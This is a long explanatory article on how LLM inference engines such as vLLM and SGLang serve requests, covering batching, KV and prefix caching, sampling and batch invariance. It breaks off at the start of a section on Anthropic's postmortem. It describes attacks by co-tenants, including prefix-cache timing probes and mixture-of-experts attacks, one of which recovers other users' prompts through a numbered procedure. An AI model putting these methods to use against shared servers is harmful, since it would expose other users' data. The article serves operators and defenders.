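# Serving large language models: how the infrastructure works and how its faults leak data, change outputs or expose weights

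## How a serving stack turns a request into an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time.

Most people who use a large model send requests over a network to an operator, which runs the model on a *serving stack* (all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer). The central part of the stack is the *inference engine*, the program that loads the weights, schedules requests and produces tokens. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are open source, so anyone can inspect how they work. The big AI companies publish much less about theirs.

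Operators rarely give each user their own machine. One set of weights serves many *tenants*, the customers or users who share the same servers, at once, and the price of the service depends on this sharing. The arrangement can cause harm in three ways: one user's data can reach another person, the answers can differ from those the tested model would give, and someone can steal the weights, which must be ready for use on every machine that answers requests. All three are made possible by what tenants share along a request's path and by the copies that each stage keeps.

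### From the gateway to the queue

Suppose a user sends an 8,000-token prompt consisting of a long contract followed by a question. The prompt first reaches a gateway, which handles every tenant's traffic and typically checks the user's credentials, counts usage against a limit and writes a log. Encryption protects the prompt across the internet but usually ends at the gateway or shortly behind it, after which the operator's machines handle the contract as readable text. If the gateway's log includes prompts, it will hold a copy of the contract, possibly for months after the user receives the answer.

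A router then picks a server, because a busy operator runs several replicas of the model. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walkthrough of the engine's code as of August 2025, explains how vLLM chooses. It scores each replica as four times its waiting requests plus its running requests, and picks the one with the lowest score. A replica with 3 requests waiting and 10 running scores 22, so vLLM would instead pick one with none waiting and 20 running, which scores 20. Which server receives the contract therefore depends on other users' traffic.

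On that machine, an API server process turns the text into token numbers, attaches the user's settings and passes the result to the engine core, where a scheduler puts it in a queue. The default order is first come, first served, but operators can also assign priorities in vLLM. The arithmetic runs on accelerator chips called GPUs, each with its own worker process, according to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*. Counting the API server and engine core, a server with four GPUs runs at least six processes, and the contract's token numbers pass through all of them.

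The engine loads the model's weights when it starts, before any request arrives. It reads the weight files from disk and copies them through ordinary memory into GPU memory. By default, it reads them from the folder where the tools of Hugging Face, a public repository of models, keep their downloads. Depending on the loading option, the engine either reads the whole file into ordinary memory first or fetches parts as it needs them. A running server can therefore hold the weights as files on disk, as leftover data in ordinary memory and as the working copy in GPU memory.

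### Why requests run together

The model handles the contract in two phases. In *prefill*, it processes all 8,000 tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it generates the rest one token per pass, because each new token depends on the one before.

Both phases rely on attention, which lets a token draw on the text before it. In every layer, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier key, turns the products into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the engine stores them in the *KV cache*. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole contract for every token of the answer.

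Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but during decode they mostly sit idle, waiting for data. To produce even one token, the GPU must read all the weights and the request's whole KV cache from its memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, therefore limits the speed of decode. Prefill throughput is typically 3 to 10 times that of decode, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

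Batching is the remedy. If 50 requests decode together, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them 50 times. How many can join depends on memory, and the sum is short:

KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. A KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. Models of about 70 billion weights commonly have 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. That comes to 327,680 bytes per token, so the 8,000-token contract takes about 2.6 GB.

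The weights of such a model, at 2 bytes each, take up 140 GB. Four GPUs with 80 GB each have 320 GB in total, and vLLM uses 92% of that by default, or about 294 GB. After the weights and a little working space, about 150 GB remains for the KV cache, enough for 57 requests of this length.

Operators batch requests because the GPUs then read much less data per token. For a request running alone, they read about 143 GB per token, 140 GB of it weights. With 57 requests in the batch, each pass reads about 289 GB but produces 57 tokens, or about 5 GB per token. Each user's text arrives at roughly half the speed, but the server as a whole produces about 28 times as much. This estimate ignores the time spent on arithmetic and on traffic between chips, so a real server gains less.

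The cache memory needed per token depends on the model's design. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates about 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, more than double the figure above, even though OPT-13B is a much smaller model. OPT-13B stores separate keys and values for every attention head, whereas in newer designs several heads share one set. Operators can also store the cache in 8-bit numbers, which halves its size and doubles the batch but loses some precision.

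### Continuous batching

Early servers treated a batch as a fixed group. Requests that arrived first waited for others to fill the group, short answers waited for the longest one to finish, and the server padded the texts to equal length, which wasted computation on filler. Orca, a serving system that came before vLLM, scheduled each decoding step separately. Kwon and colleagues explain that the system removes finished requests and admits new ones after each step, so a new request waits for one step rather than a whole batch. This method is called *continuous batching* and is standard in current engines.

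In vLLM each step has three parts. The scheduler chooses what to run, the GPUs do one pass through the model, and the engine appends the new tokens and checks which answers are complete. For the pass, Gordic explains, the engine joins all the requests into one long sequence. Position numbers and masks then restrict each request's attention to its own tokens. Nothing physical keeps the contract apart from the texts of 56 strangers. Bookkeeping does. (Even when the bookkeeping is right, the size of the batch can shift the last digits of the arithmetic, and sometimes the answer with them.)

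A long prompt could still delay the other requests, since its prefill might fill a whole step. *Chunked prefill* prevents this by splitting the prefill into slices. The scheduler has a token budget for each step, serves the decoding requests first and uses what is left for prefill. With a budget of 2,048 tokens and 56 other requests decoding, 1,992 tokens per step are left for the contract, and its prefill takes five steps. A larger budget shortens the *time to first token*, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, but makes other users' text arrive less smoothly.

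Red Hat (2025) described chunked prefill as always active in V1, the rewritten vLLM engine, but the current vLLM guide describes it as on by default "whenever possible", and the server has a switch to turn it off. In SGLang, operators turn it off by setting the chunk size to −1.

### Paged memory

The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so engines before vLLM reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest permitted text. In the systems Kwon and colleagues profiled, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV cache memory held the keys and values of actual tokens. At those rates, the 150 GB in the example would hold between 12 and 22 requests instead of 57.

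Their solution, *PagedAttention*, borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the KV cache into small, equal-sized blocks and allocates them as the text grows. Each request has a *block table* that records which physical block holds the cache for each stretch of its text. The attention code uses this table to find the blocks, so they can be anywhere in memory. In the paper's example, each block holds four tokens, so a seven-token prompt fills physical block 7 and three of the four places in block 1. The first token of the answer takes the remaining place, and the engine allocates physical block 3 for the next token. The only wasted space is in each request's last block. With vLLM's usual 16 tokens per block, that is space for at most 15 tokens, or about 5 MB in the running example.

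Two requests can also point to the same physical block. The engine tracks how many requests use each block, and if one needs to write to a shared block, the engine first gives it its own copy. An operating system does the same when two programs share a page of memory.

On A100 GPUs, with models of 13 to 175 billion weights, vLLM served 2 to 4 times as many requests as Orca and another older system at the same latency. Both comparison systems are long out of date, so the ratio doesn't help in choosing an engine today. The current vLLM still uses the same design.

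When blocks still run out, the engine preempts some requests by dropping their KV cache and putting the requests back in the queue. The 2023 version could move the dropped blocks to ordinary memory and fetch them later. The V1 engine recomputes them by default, which has lower overhead in the new design, according to vLLM. A user whose request is preempted sees the answer pause because of other tenants' requests.

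### Prefix caching

Many prompts begin with the same text, because an application puts the same instructions before every question and a chat resends its whole history with each message. *Prefix caching* reuses the KV cache from an earlier request when a new prompt begins with the same text.

The engine finds matching blocks by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. It computes each full block's hash from the previous block's hash, the block's own tokens, and extras such as the identity of an image in the prompt. Because each hash includes the previous one, two blocks match only if everything before them also matches. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with four-token blocks in which a second prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The first eight tokens hit the cache. The other two are in a block whose remaining tokens differ, so the engine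 computes that block afresh. Since version 0.11, vLLM's default hash function has been SHA-256, a cryptographic function that makes it practically impossible for two different texts to get the same hash.

If a colleague now sends the same contract with another question, the server skips almost all of the prefill and uses one copy of the contract's keys and values for both requests. By default, a stranger's request with the same contract would match too, because the hash covers the text and doesn't identify the sender. A request can include a *salt*, an extra value that limits reuse to requests with the same salt. A match also makes the first token arrive sooner, so a patient stranger can test whether someone has already sent a given text by measuring how long that token takes.

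When the answer is complete, the engine adds the cached blocks to its list of free blocks without erasing them, and it overwrites the least recently used ones first. On a quiet server, the contract's keys and values may therefore stay in GPU memory for a long time. In the code that Gordic read, the engine also kept each cached block's token numbers next to its hash, and those numbers convert directly back to text.

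Red Hat reported in April 2025 that prefix caching had become the default in vLLM, and it still seems to be. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, studied a vLLM 0.28.0 server with real users. His launch command has no option for prefix caching, yet the server's counters recorded 568,208 cache hits among 1,393,313 tokens, or 41%. Some of these hits may come from his own test prompts. SGLang has a flag to disable its prefix cache, so its operators also have to opt out.

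### Choosing and sending the next token

At the end of each pass the model has given every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*. The sampler turns the scores into a choice, and it does so with the settings that came with each user's request. It divides the logits by the *temperature* T and converts them to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a low temperature favours the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes that token (*greedy* decoding). Filters may then remove unlikely tokens. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely ones, and *top-p* keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens reach 0.91, so the sampler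 drops the third and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

The last step is to draw a token at random, using random numbers that a generator derives from a *seed*, a number that determines the whole series of draws. Rinberg and colleagues describe two common methods. The inverse transform draws one number between 0 and 1 and adds up the token probabilities in order until the total passes that number. A draw of 0.8 is above the first token's probability of 0.73, so the second token is chosen. The Gumbel-max method, which vLLM uses, gives each token a noise term g = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the largest ln p + g. If the noise is 0.2 for the first token and 1.5 for the second, the totals are −0.11 and 0.19, and the second token is chosen by a margin of 0.30.

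Both methods choose each token with exactly its probability. Given the same probabilities and seed, each also chooses the same token every time. An auditor who knows the seed can recompute the noise and see which token should have been chosen, and by what margin. But when two candidates are nearly tied, even a tiny numerical difference in the probabilities can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

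The engine converts the chosen token to text, checks whether the answer is complete, and sends the text back through the API server and the gateway. An answer is complete when it reaches a length limit or when the model produces a special end token or a stop phrase that the user set. By default, vLLM sends each token as soon as it is ready. An operator can have it send several tokens together, which reduces the server's work but makes the text arrive in bursts. If the gateway logs responses, it may keep another copy of the finished answer.

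### Additions to the basic path

*Speculative decoding* is another way to speed up decode. A faster method drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. Let q be the probability that the draft method gave to a token and p the probability that the large model gives it. If p is at least q, the engine keeps the token; otherwise it keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens with p > q, in proportion to p − q. A drafted token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.3 is therefore kept 60% of the time, so it appears with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals p. A token with p > q appears with probability q from the draft, and the replacement draws add the remaining p − q.

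So the answers follow the large model's probabilities, and a draft of k tokens can yield up to k + 1 tokens in one pass. The guarantee covers only the probabilities, so an engine given the same seed may well produce different text with speculation on than off. In the version of vLLM that Gordic examined, an operator had to configure the feature, and vLLM drafted with simple methods, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposing whatever followed it.

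*Adapters* let tenants share a base model while each uses a customized version of it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, usually of a type called LoRA, that the engine applies on top of the shared ones. In vLLM, adapter support is off by default, and when it is turned on, each batch can use only one adapter unless the operator raises the limit. The same text produces different keys and values under different adapters, so the engine includes the adapter's identity in the prefix cache's hash. If it didn't, one customer's model would reuse keys and values computed with another customer's adapter whenever their prompts began with the same cached text.

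A model that does not fit on one chip has to be split across several. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results during the forward pass. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds different layers. *Mixture of experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, can also be split by placing different experts on different GPUs. Data parallelism copies the whole model to serve more requests. One of four GPUs in a tensor-parallel group holds about a quarter of the weights, so a thief would also need the other three, but these are usually in the same machine. Each replica added for data parallelism is another complete copy to protect from theft.

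Some operators run prefill and decode on separate servers so that long prompts do not slow answers already being generated. The prefill server must then transfer the KV cache, which is 2.6 GB for the contract, to the decode server. In the setup Gordic describes, the prefill server writes the cache to a dedicated storage service, and the decode server reads it from there. Data derived from the prompt therefore crosses an internal network and is stored in one more place. vLLM can also move cache blocks to ordinary memory to free space on the GPU, but only if the operator reserves room for them.

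### Who can cause harm

Four parties can bring about the harms named at the start, and each has a different reach.

| Party | One user's data reaches another person | Answers differ from the tested model's | Weights leave the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Timing the shared cache; provoking a fault in it | Provoking a fault that corrupts shared state | Only through a further flaw that gives control of the server |
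| Network observer | Sizes and timing of encrypted messages | No, while encryption holds | No |
| Intruder or insider on the server | Reading logs, memory or stored caches | Swapping the model or altering the software | Copying files, or hiding the weights in ordinary responses |
| Nobody (a bug) | Mixed-up cache blocks or replies | Faulty code or settings | Files left open by mistake |

The tenant needs no special access. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool that sends overlapping, individually valid requests to an engine and varies their timing. They ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model for speed, and report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers have confirmed. One bug put a wrong value from somebody else's request into a victim's answer,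 and the server reported no error. With another, one client's requests increased other users' time to first token 1,361-fold and then stalled those users' requests completely. The stall is a different kind of fault because it doesn't leak data or change outputs, but it also results from users sharing an engine.

Ordinary traffic can also trigger such a bug, which is why "nobody" has its own row. An operator who looks only for attackers will miss it, as will one who tests requests one at a time, because several of these faults appear only when requests overlap.

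Only an intruder or insider can cause all three harms directly. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the weights are hard to guard because servers that answer the public have to send data out, often hundreds of gigabytes a day across a data centre. By comparison, the 70-billion-weight model in the example is 140 GB.

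## Batching requests so that one does not change another's answer

In exact arithmetic, a request would get the same answer alone or in a batch, because the engine computes each answer only from that request's own tokens. But computers round their results, and on most servers the batch size affects the rounding. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers depending on how busy the server is, even at temperature 0. In some mixture-of-experts models, other requests also affect the answer in a second, much stronger way, because tokens from different users share a limited number of places in the same sub-networks.

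### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the rest of 1,253.4 doesn't fit. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the standard account of the problem in September 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* opens with this example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

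(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Language models usually run on much less precise numbers than scientific computing does. The common 16-bit format BF16 stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Just above 1, the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers is about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the total, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In FP32 both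 orders give the same total.

### How the batch size changes the order

A server that received exactly the same batch again would give exactly the same outputs. The *kernels* (small GPU programs, each of which performs one operation) that produce a model's answers do not combine partial results in the order they finish. Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, blame that order for changes in output, because a GPU performs thousands of additions at once. Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues' explanation and disagrees. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

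The batch size varies with other users' traffic, and kernels divide up their sums differently for small and large batches. This matters in the three operations in the model that add up long series of numbers.

*Normalization* keeps each token's vector at a stable scale. In the usual version, RMSNorm, the kernel squares the numbers in the vector, averages the squares and divides the vector by the square root of the average. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores takes a whole token and adds up its squares in order. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits one token's sum among several of them. For eight squares, one core would add s1 through s8 in order, while two cores would compute (s1 + s2 + s3 + s4) and (s5 + s6 + s7 + s8) and then add the halves. The two totals are mathematically equal, but rounding may make the computed results differ.

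*Matrix multiplication* applies the weights to the token vectors, and every number in the result is a long sum of products. The kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each core a tile. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile. It may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, and these add in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs exaggerate the problem, since products as large as a million nearly cancel, but the row's result clearly depended on whether other rows were processed with it.

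*Attention* adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens of a request. During decode each request has only one new token, so the kernel spreads the request's KV cache over several cores. A cache of 1,000 tokens might fall into four pieces of 250 when the batch is small and two pieces of 500 when it is larger. The way the engine slices the request also matters. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. A kernel that treats the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, whereas the same 128 tokens with nothing cached fill exactly four. A hit in the prefix cache can therefore change the last digits even when the cached data are correct. (Reuse of the wrong data is a different and worse fault.)

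### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most of these differences have no visible effect, but one that changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks also changes the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a prompt for which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two words moved by almost six percentage points because rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

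To measure how often this happens in an ordinary setting, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences arose later, at other points where the top candidates for the next token had nearly equal scores.

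Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights in twelve setups each, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed somewhere between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on another set, AIME'24, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups.

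It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the setups vary the hardware as well as the batch. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two models in the study that do not write out long reasoning also varied less on AIME'24, by under 2 points. That makes sense, because a longer answer has more near-ties.

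An auditor can tell rounding from a fault by checking the first token where two answers differ. If rounding caused the difference, the two candidate tokens should have almost the same probability. If one was far more probable, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and a bug is more plausible, such as the faulty top-k operation that Anthropic found in its servers in 2025. An auditor who recomputes answers on a second machine should also expect some mismatches from rounding alone.

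### Fixing the order

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by making every kernel add each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. For normalization, one core always handles a whole token, which makes small batches a little slower. Matrix multiplication uses a single tile size and instruction for every batch, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. For attention, the engine writes new keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so that old and new tokens have the same layout. The kernel then cuts the cache into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

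With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a much smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

The two big open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, both support batch-invariant inference, but an operator has to turn it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs, AMD's Instinct line and some Intel chips. SGLang's mode at first covered only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model. The mode also supports sampling at temperatures above 0, with a seed for each request.

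SGLang's developers reported tests of its deterministic mode in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025). They took prompts of different lengths from one long text, batched them at random and repeated this 50 times. In normal mode one of the prompts produced 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every prompt produced only one. Deterministic mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster attention kernels they tried, and 45% to 55% slower with a third. They recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

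Measurements from 2026 show a larger slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's mode more than doubled latency on models of 8 and 14 billion weights. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested both engines on several GPUs with larger models and found 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency per token. Both papers propose faster alternatives, so the researchers had a reason to pick workloads on which the existing modes perform badly. But every measurement shows some slowdown, and an operator should measure it on its own traffic before promising anything.

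One request that needs determinism can also slow down others in its batch that don't. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the whole batch then has to run on the slow kernels, and total throughput fell by 56% in the paper's test.

The proposed alternatives avoid replacing every fast kernel. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, but that results can change when the engine picks different kernels for different batches. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice, and it ran at 1.04 to 1.17 times normal latency. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch constant, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. *CoRun* (2026) explains why a constant shape is enough. Many kernels are *position-invariant*, meaning that in a batch of a given shape, a request gets the same result wherever it sits and whatever the other requests contain. An engine that pads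 each batch to a repeatable shape can therefore keep most of these kernels unchanged. So far, these favourable figures come from the systems' own developers.

Even the slow modes don't prevent every difference in output. *Vosti* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires logits to match bit for bit when batch sizes, prefill chunks and reuse of cached prefixes vary. Both engines' modes failed it in some cases. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares output with and without speculative decoding. The test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs even with batch invariance on. Batch-invariant kernels also keep results consistent only within one GPU architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), so a fleet with several architectures can still give different answers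 to the same request. It is therefore best to check that the flag works, and comparing logits is a stricter check than comparing text because two runs can produce the same words from slightly different logits.

### Whether batching changes refusals

Changing a sentence about someone's birthplace does little harm, but turning a refusal into compliance might do more. A small shift could have this effect when the model is almost evenly split between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested for this effect at temperature 0, mostly on small models of 1 to 3 billion weights.

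In the first of his four experiments, Kadadekar estimates that changing the batch changed the model's behaviour on about 0.16% of safety prompts. Automatic scoring had put the rate at 0.51%, compared with 0.14% for ordinary knowledge and reasoning prompts, which suggested a safety problem. But when he read 63 of the changed cases himself, he found only 17 real changes of behaviour. The rest were mostly refusals in different words that the scorer had misread.

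In the second experiment, which covered 15 models, the difference between safety and ordinary prompts disappeared (the ratio was 0.94). Rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching seems to have made models slightly more cautious, if anything. The best predictor of a model's rate was how much its outputs varied under batching in general.

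The third experiment tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect. This null result is weak because the experiment could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first experiment, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes, 28 went from safe to unsafe, the opposite of the tendency across the 15 models. Neither Kadadekar nor I would route traffic based on so few cases.

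The last experiment gives the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. Standard vLLM changed 22 of the verdicts again, and the batch-invariant mode changed none, which ties these changes to the arithmetic. He chose those prompts because they were unstable, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often verdicts change in ordinary traffic.

The effect exists but appears to be rare, at least in small models. One person did the scoring by hand, and the rates may not carry over to models a hundred times larger. He advises running safety tests with the same batch settings and kernels that will be used to serve users, which is sensible and takes little extra work.

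### When experts have limited room

The effects described so far depend mainly on the number and length of the other requests in a batch. In some mixture of experts models, the content of those requests can also affect the answer.

In such a model a small *router* network chooses the highest-scoring experts for each token. If most tokens favour the same expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck while others sit idle. Some designs therefore give each expert a capacity:

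capacity = k × C × tokens in the batch / number of experts

Here k is the number of experts per token and C is a slack factor. If two users with two tokens each share two experts, and k and C are both 1, each expert has room for 1 × 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 tokens. The router works through the batch in order, and it ranks expert 1 highest for both of the second user's tokens.

| First user's tokens prefer | Expert 1 receives | Expert 2 receives | Second user's tokens |
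|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | Second user's two tokens | First user's two tokens | Processed as intended |
| Expert 1 | First user's two tokens | Nothing | Find expert 1 full |

In the second row, the model either skips the expert step for the second user's tokens or sends them to expert 2, depending on the design. Either way, the second user's result changes because of another user's input. When k is 2, being first in the batch doesn't fully protect a user, because the router assigns every token's first choice before any token's second choice. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this, because they keep the order of additions constant, and here the numbers being added are different.

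Two 2024 papers from Google DeepMind turned this into attacks. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) tried to spoil another user's answer. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. The victim's prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch, put the victim's last and could see the model's scores. The attack used random search, changing a few tokens in the seven prompts and keeping the change if the right answer became less likely. At the start, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the victim's token had lost its place there, and "1" had become more likely than "2".

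The attack needs a capacity limit, which Mixtral lacks by default, so the researchers added one of 38 tokens per expert in a batch of 96. They admit this limit would almost certainly hurt quality on longer texts. The attack failed when the limit was 48 tokens, and it also failed when the victim's prompt came first.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, went after the victim's text itself. Their target was *expert-choice routing*, in which the usual selection runs in reverse and each expert takes the tokens from the whole batch that score highest for it, up to its capacity. The attack recovers a message one token at a time:

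1. The attacker fills an expert with high-scoring tokens until one place is left.
2. The attacker adds a probe made of the part of the message already known plus a guess at the next token.
3. The attacker submits the batch twice, once with the probe before the victim's message and once after it.
4. If the guess is wrong, the two tokens have different scores and the order makes no difference. If it is right, the scores tie and the last place goes to whichever token comes first, so the attacker's own output changes between the two runs.

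They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, with up to about 100 queries per token on average. Each message was a single common English word, spelled out in letters. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral with a replacement router, and they rounded some of its numbers to create ties. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's message in the same batch repeatedly. To interpret the outputs, the attacker works through every route a token could take through the experts. There are 2^16, or 65,536, routes for two layers, but 2^256 for the full 32-layer Mixtral. They call the attack infeasible against real systems for now.

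Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many mixture of experts models used the kind of order-dependent routing with capacity limits they studied, but they named no service that was open to the attack. The evidence for some popular open models is reassuring. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture of experts, and 1,000 copies of one prompt would crowd the same experts about as badly as any traffic could. If a capacity limit had been pushing tokens out, the batch-invariant kernels would probably not have produced 1,000 identical answers. Xin and colleagues also report bit-for-bit invariance for a smaller Qwen mixture of experts model in both engines. Outsiders usually can't check how closed models route tokens, so they would have to ask the operator.

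### What an operator can choose

For ordinary chat, paying a third more to several times as much per token for identical answers is hard to justify. The variants differ where the model gave competing tokens almost equal probability, and most users will never see more than one variant. Determinism is worth more when someone has to compare two runs. Engineers who are debugging need to know that a changed output comes from their change, and auditors who replay answers can test them more precisely. Determinism also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and the training software has to compute the same token probabilities as the engine that generated them. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway when the probabilities differed and the difference was left uncorrected, but ran smoothly when they matched exactly.

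Given what *LLM-42* found about mixed batches, it makes sense to run work that needs deterministic output on separate replicas. But a safety test on a deterministic replica covers only the deterministic kernels, so if users are served with the fast kernels, the operator still has to test those.

A simpler option for benchmarks is to sample many answers above temperature 0 and report the average. In Yuan and colleagues' data for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, going from 16 to 64 samples per problem cut the standard deviation between setups from 1.7 points to 0.4. They also wrote a vLLM patch, LayerCast, that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It brought the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32, though the choice between two nearly tied tokens can still change.

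Routing involves less of a trade-off, because one user could influence another's answer. Requests stay independent if the router picks each token's experts from that token's scores alone and each expert processes every token sent to it. An operator that needs a capacity limit for efficiency could apply it within each request, so that tokens compete only with others from the same request. Shuffling the batch, adding spare expert capacity or choosing experts partly at random each stopped the attack by Hayes and colleagues, but none of these removes the dependence between requests or guarantees protection. Operators should avoid expert-choice routing across different users' requests.

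An operator can test for the problem by turning on batch invariance and sending the same prompt twice, first alone and then among requests chosen to crowd the experts it uses. If the logits differ by more than a rounding error, the most likely causes are the routing or state that the requests share by mistake.

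## Releasing a served model that behaves like the one tested

Developers run safety tests on one particular *build* of a model, which consists of the weights plus the number format, compiled code, prompt formatting and sampling settings used to produce answers from them. Users often get a different build, because the operator may have compressed the weights to save memory, compiled the model for a different chip or replaced the sampling code after the tests. Batching already makes answers vary a little, and most of that variation is harmless, but a mistake in one of these changes can do much more damage. Such a mistake can take weeks to find because the answers still look fluent and the server logs no errors.

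### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such mistakes in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and sells access through its own API and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. In early August 2025, users began to complain that answers had become worse. The complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August.

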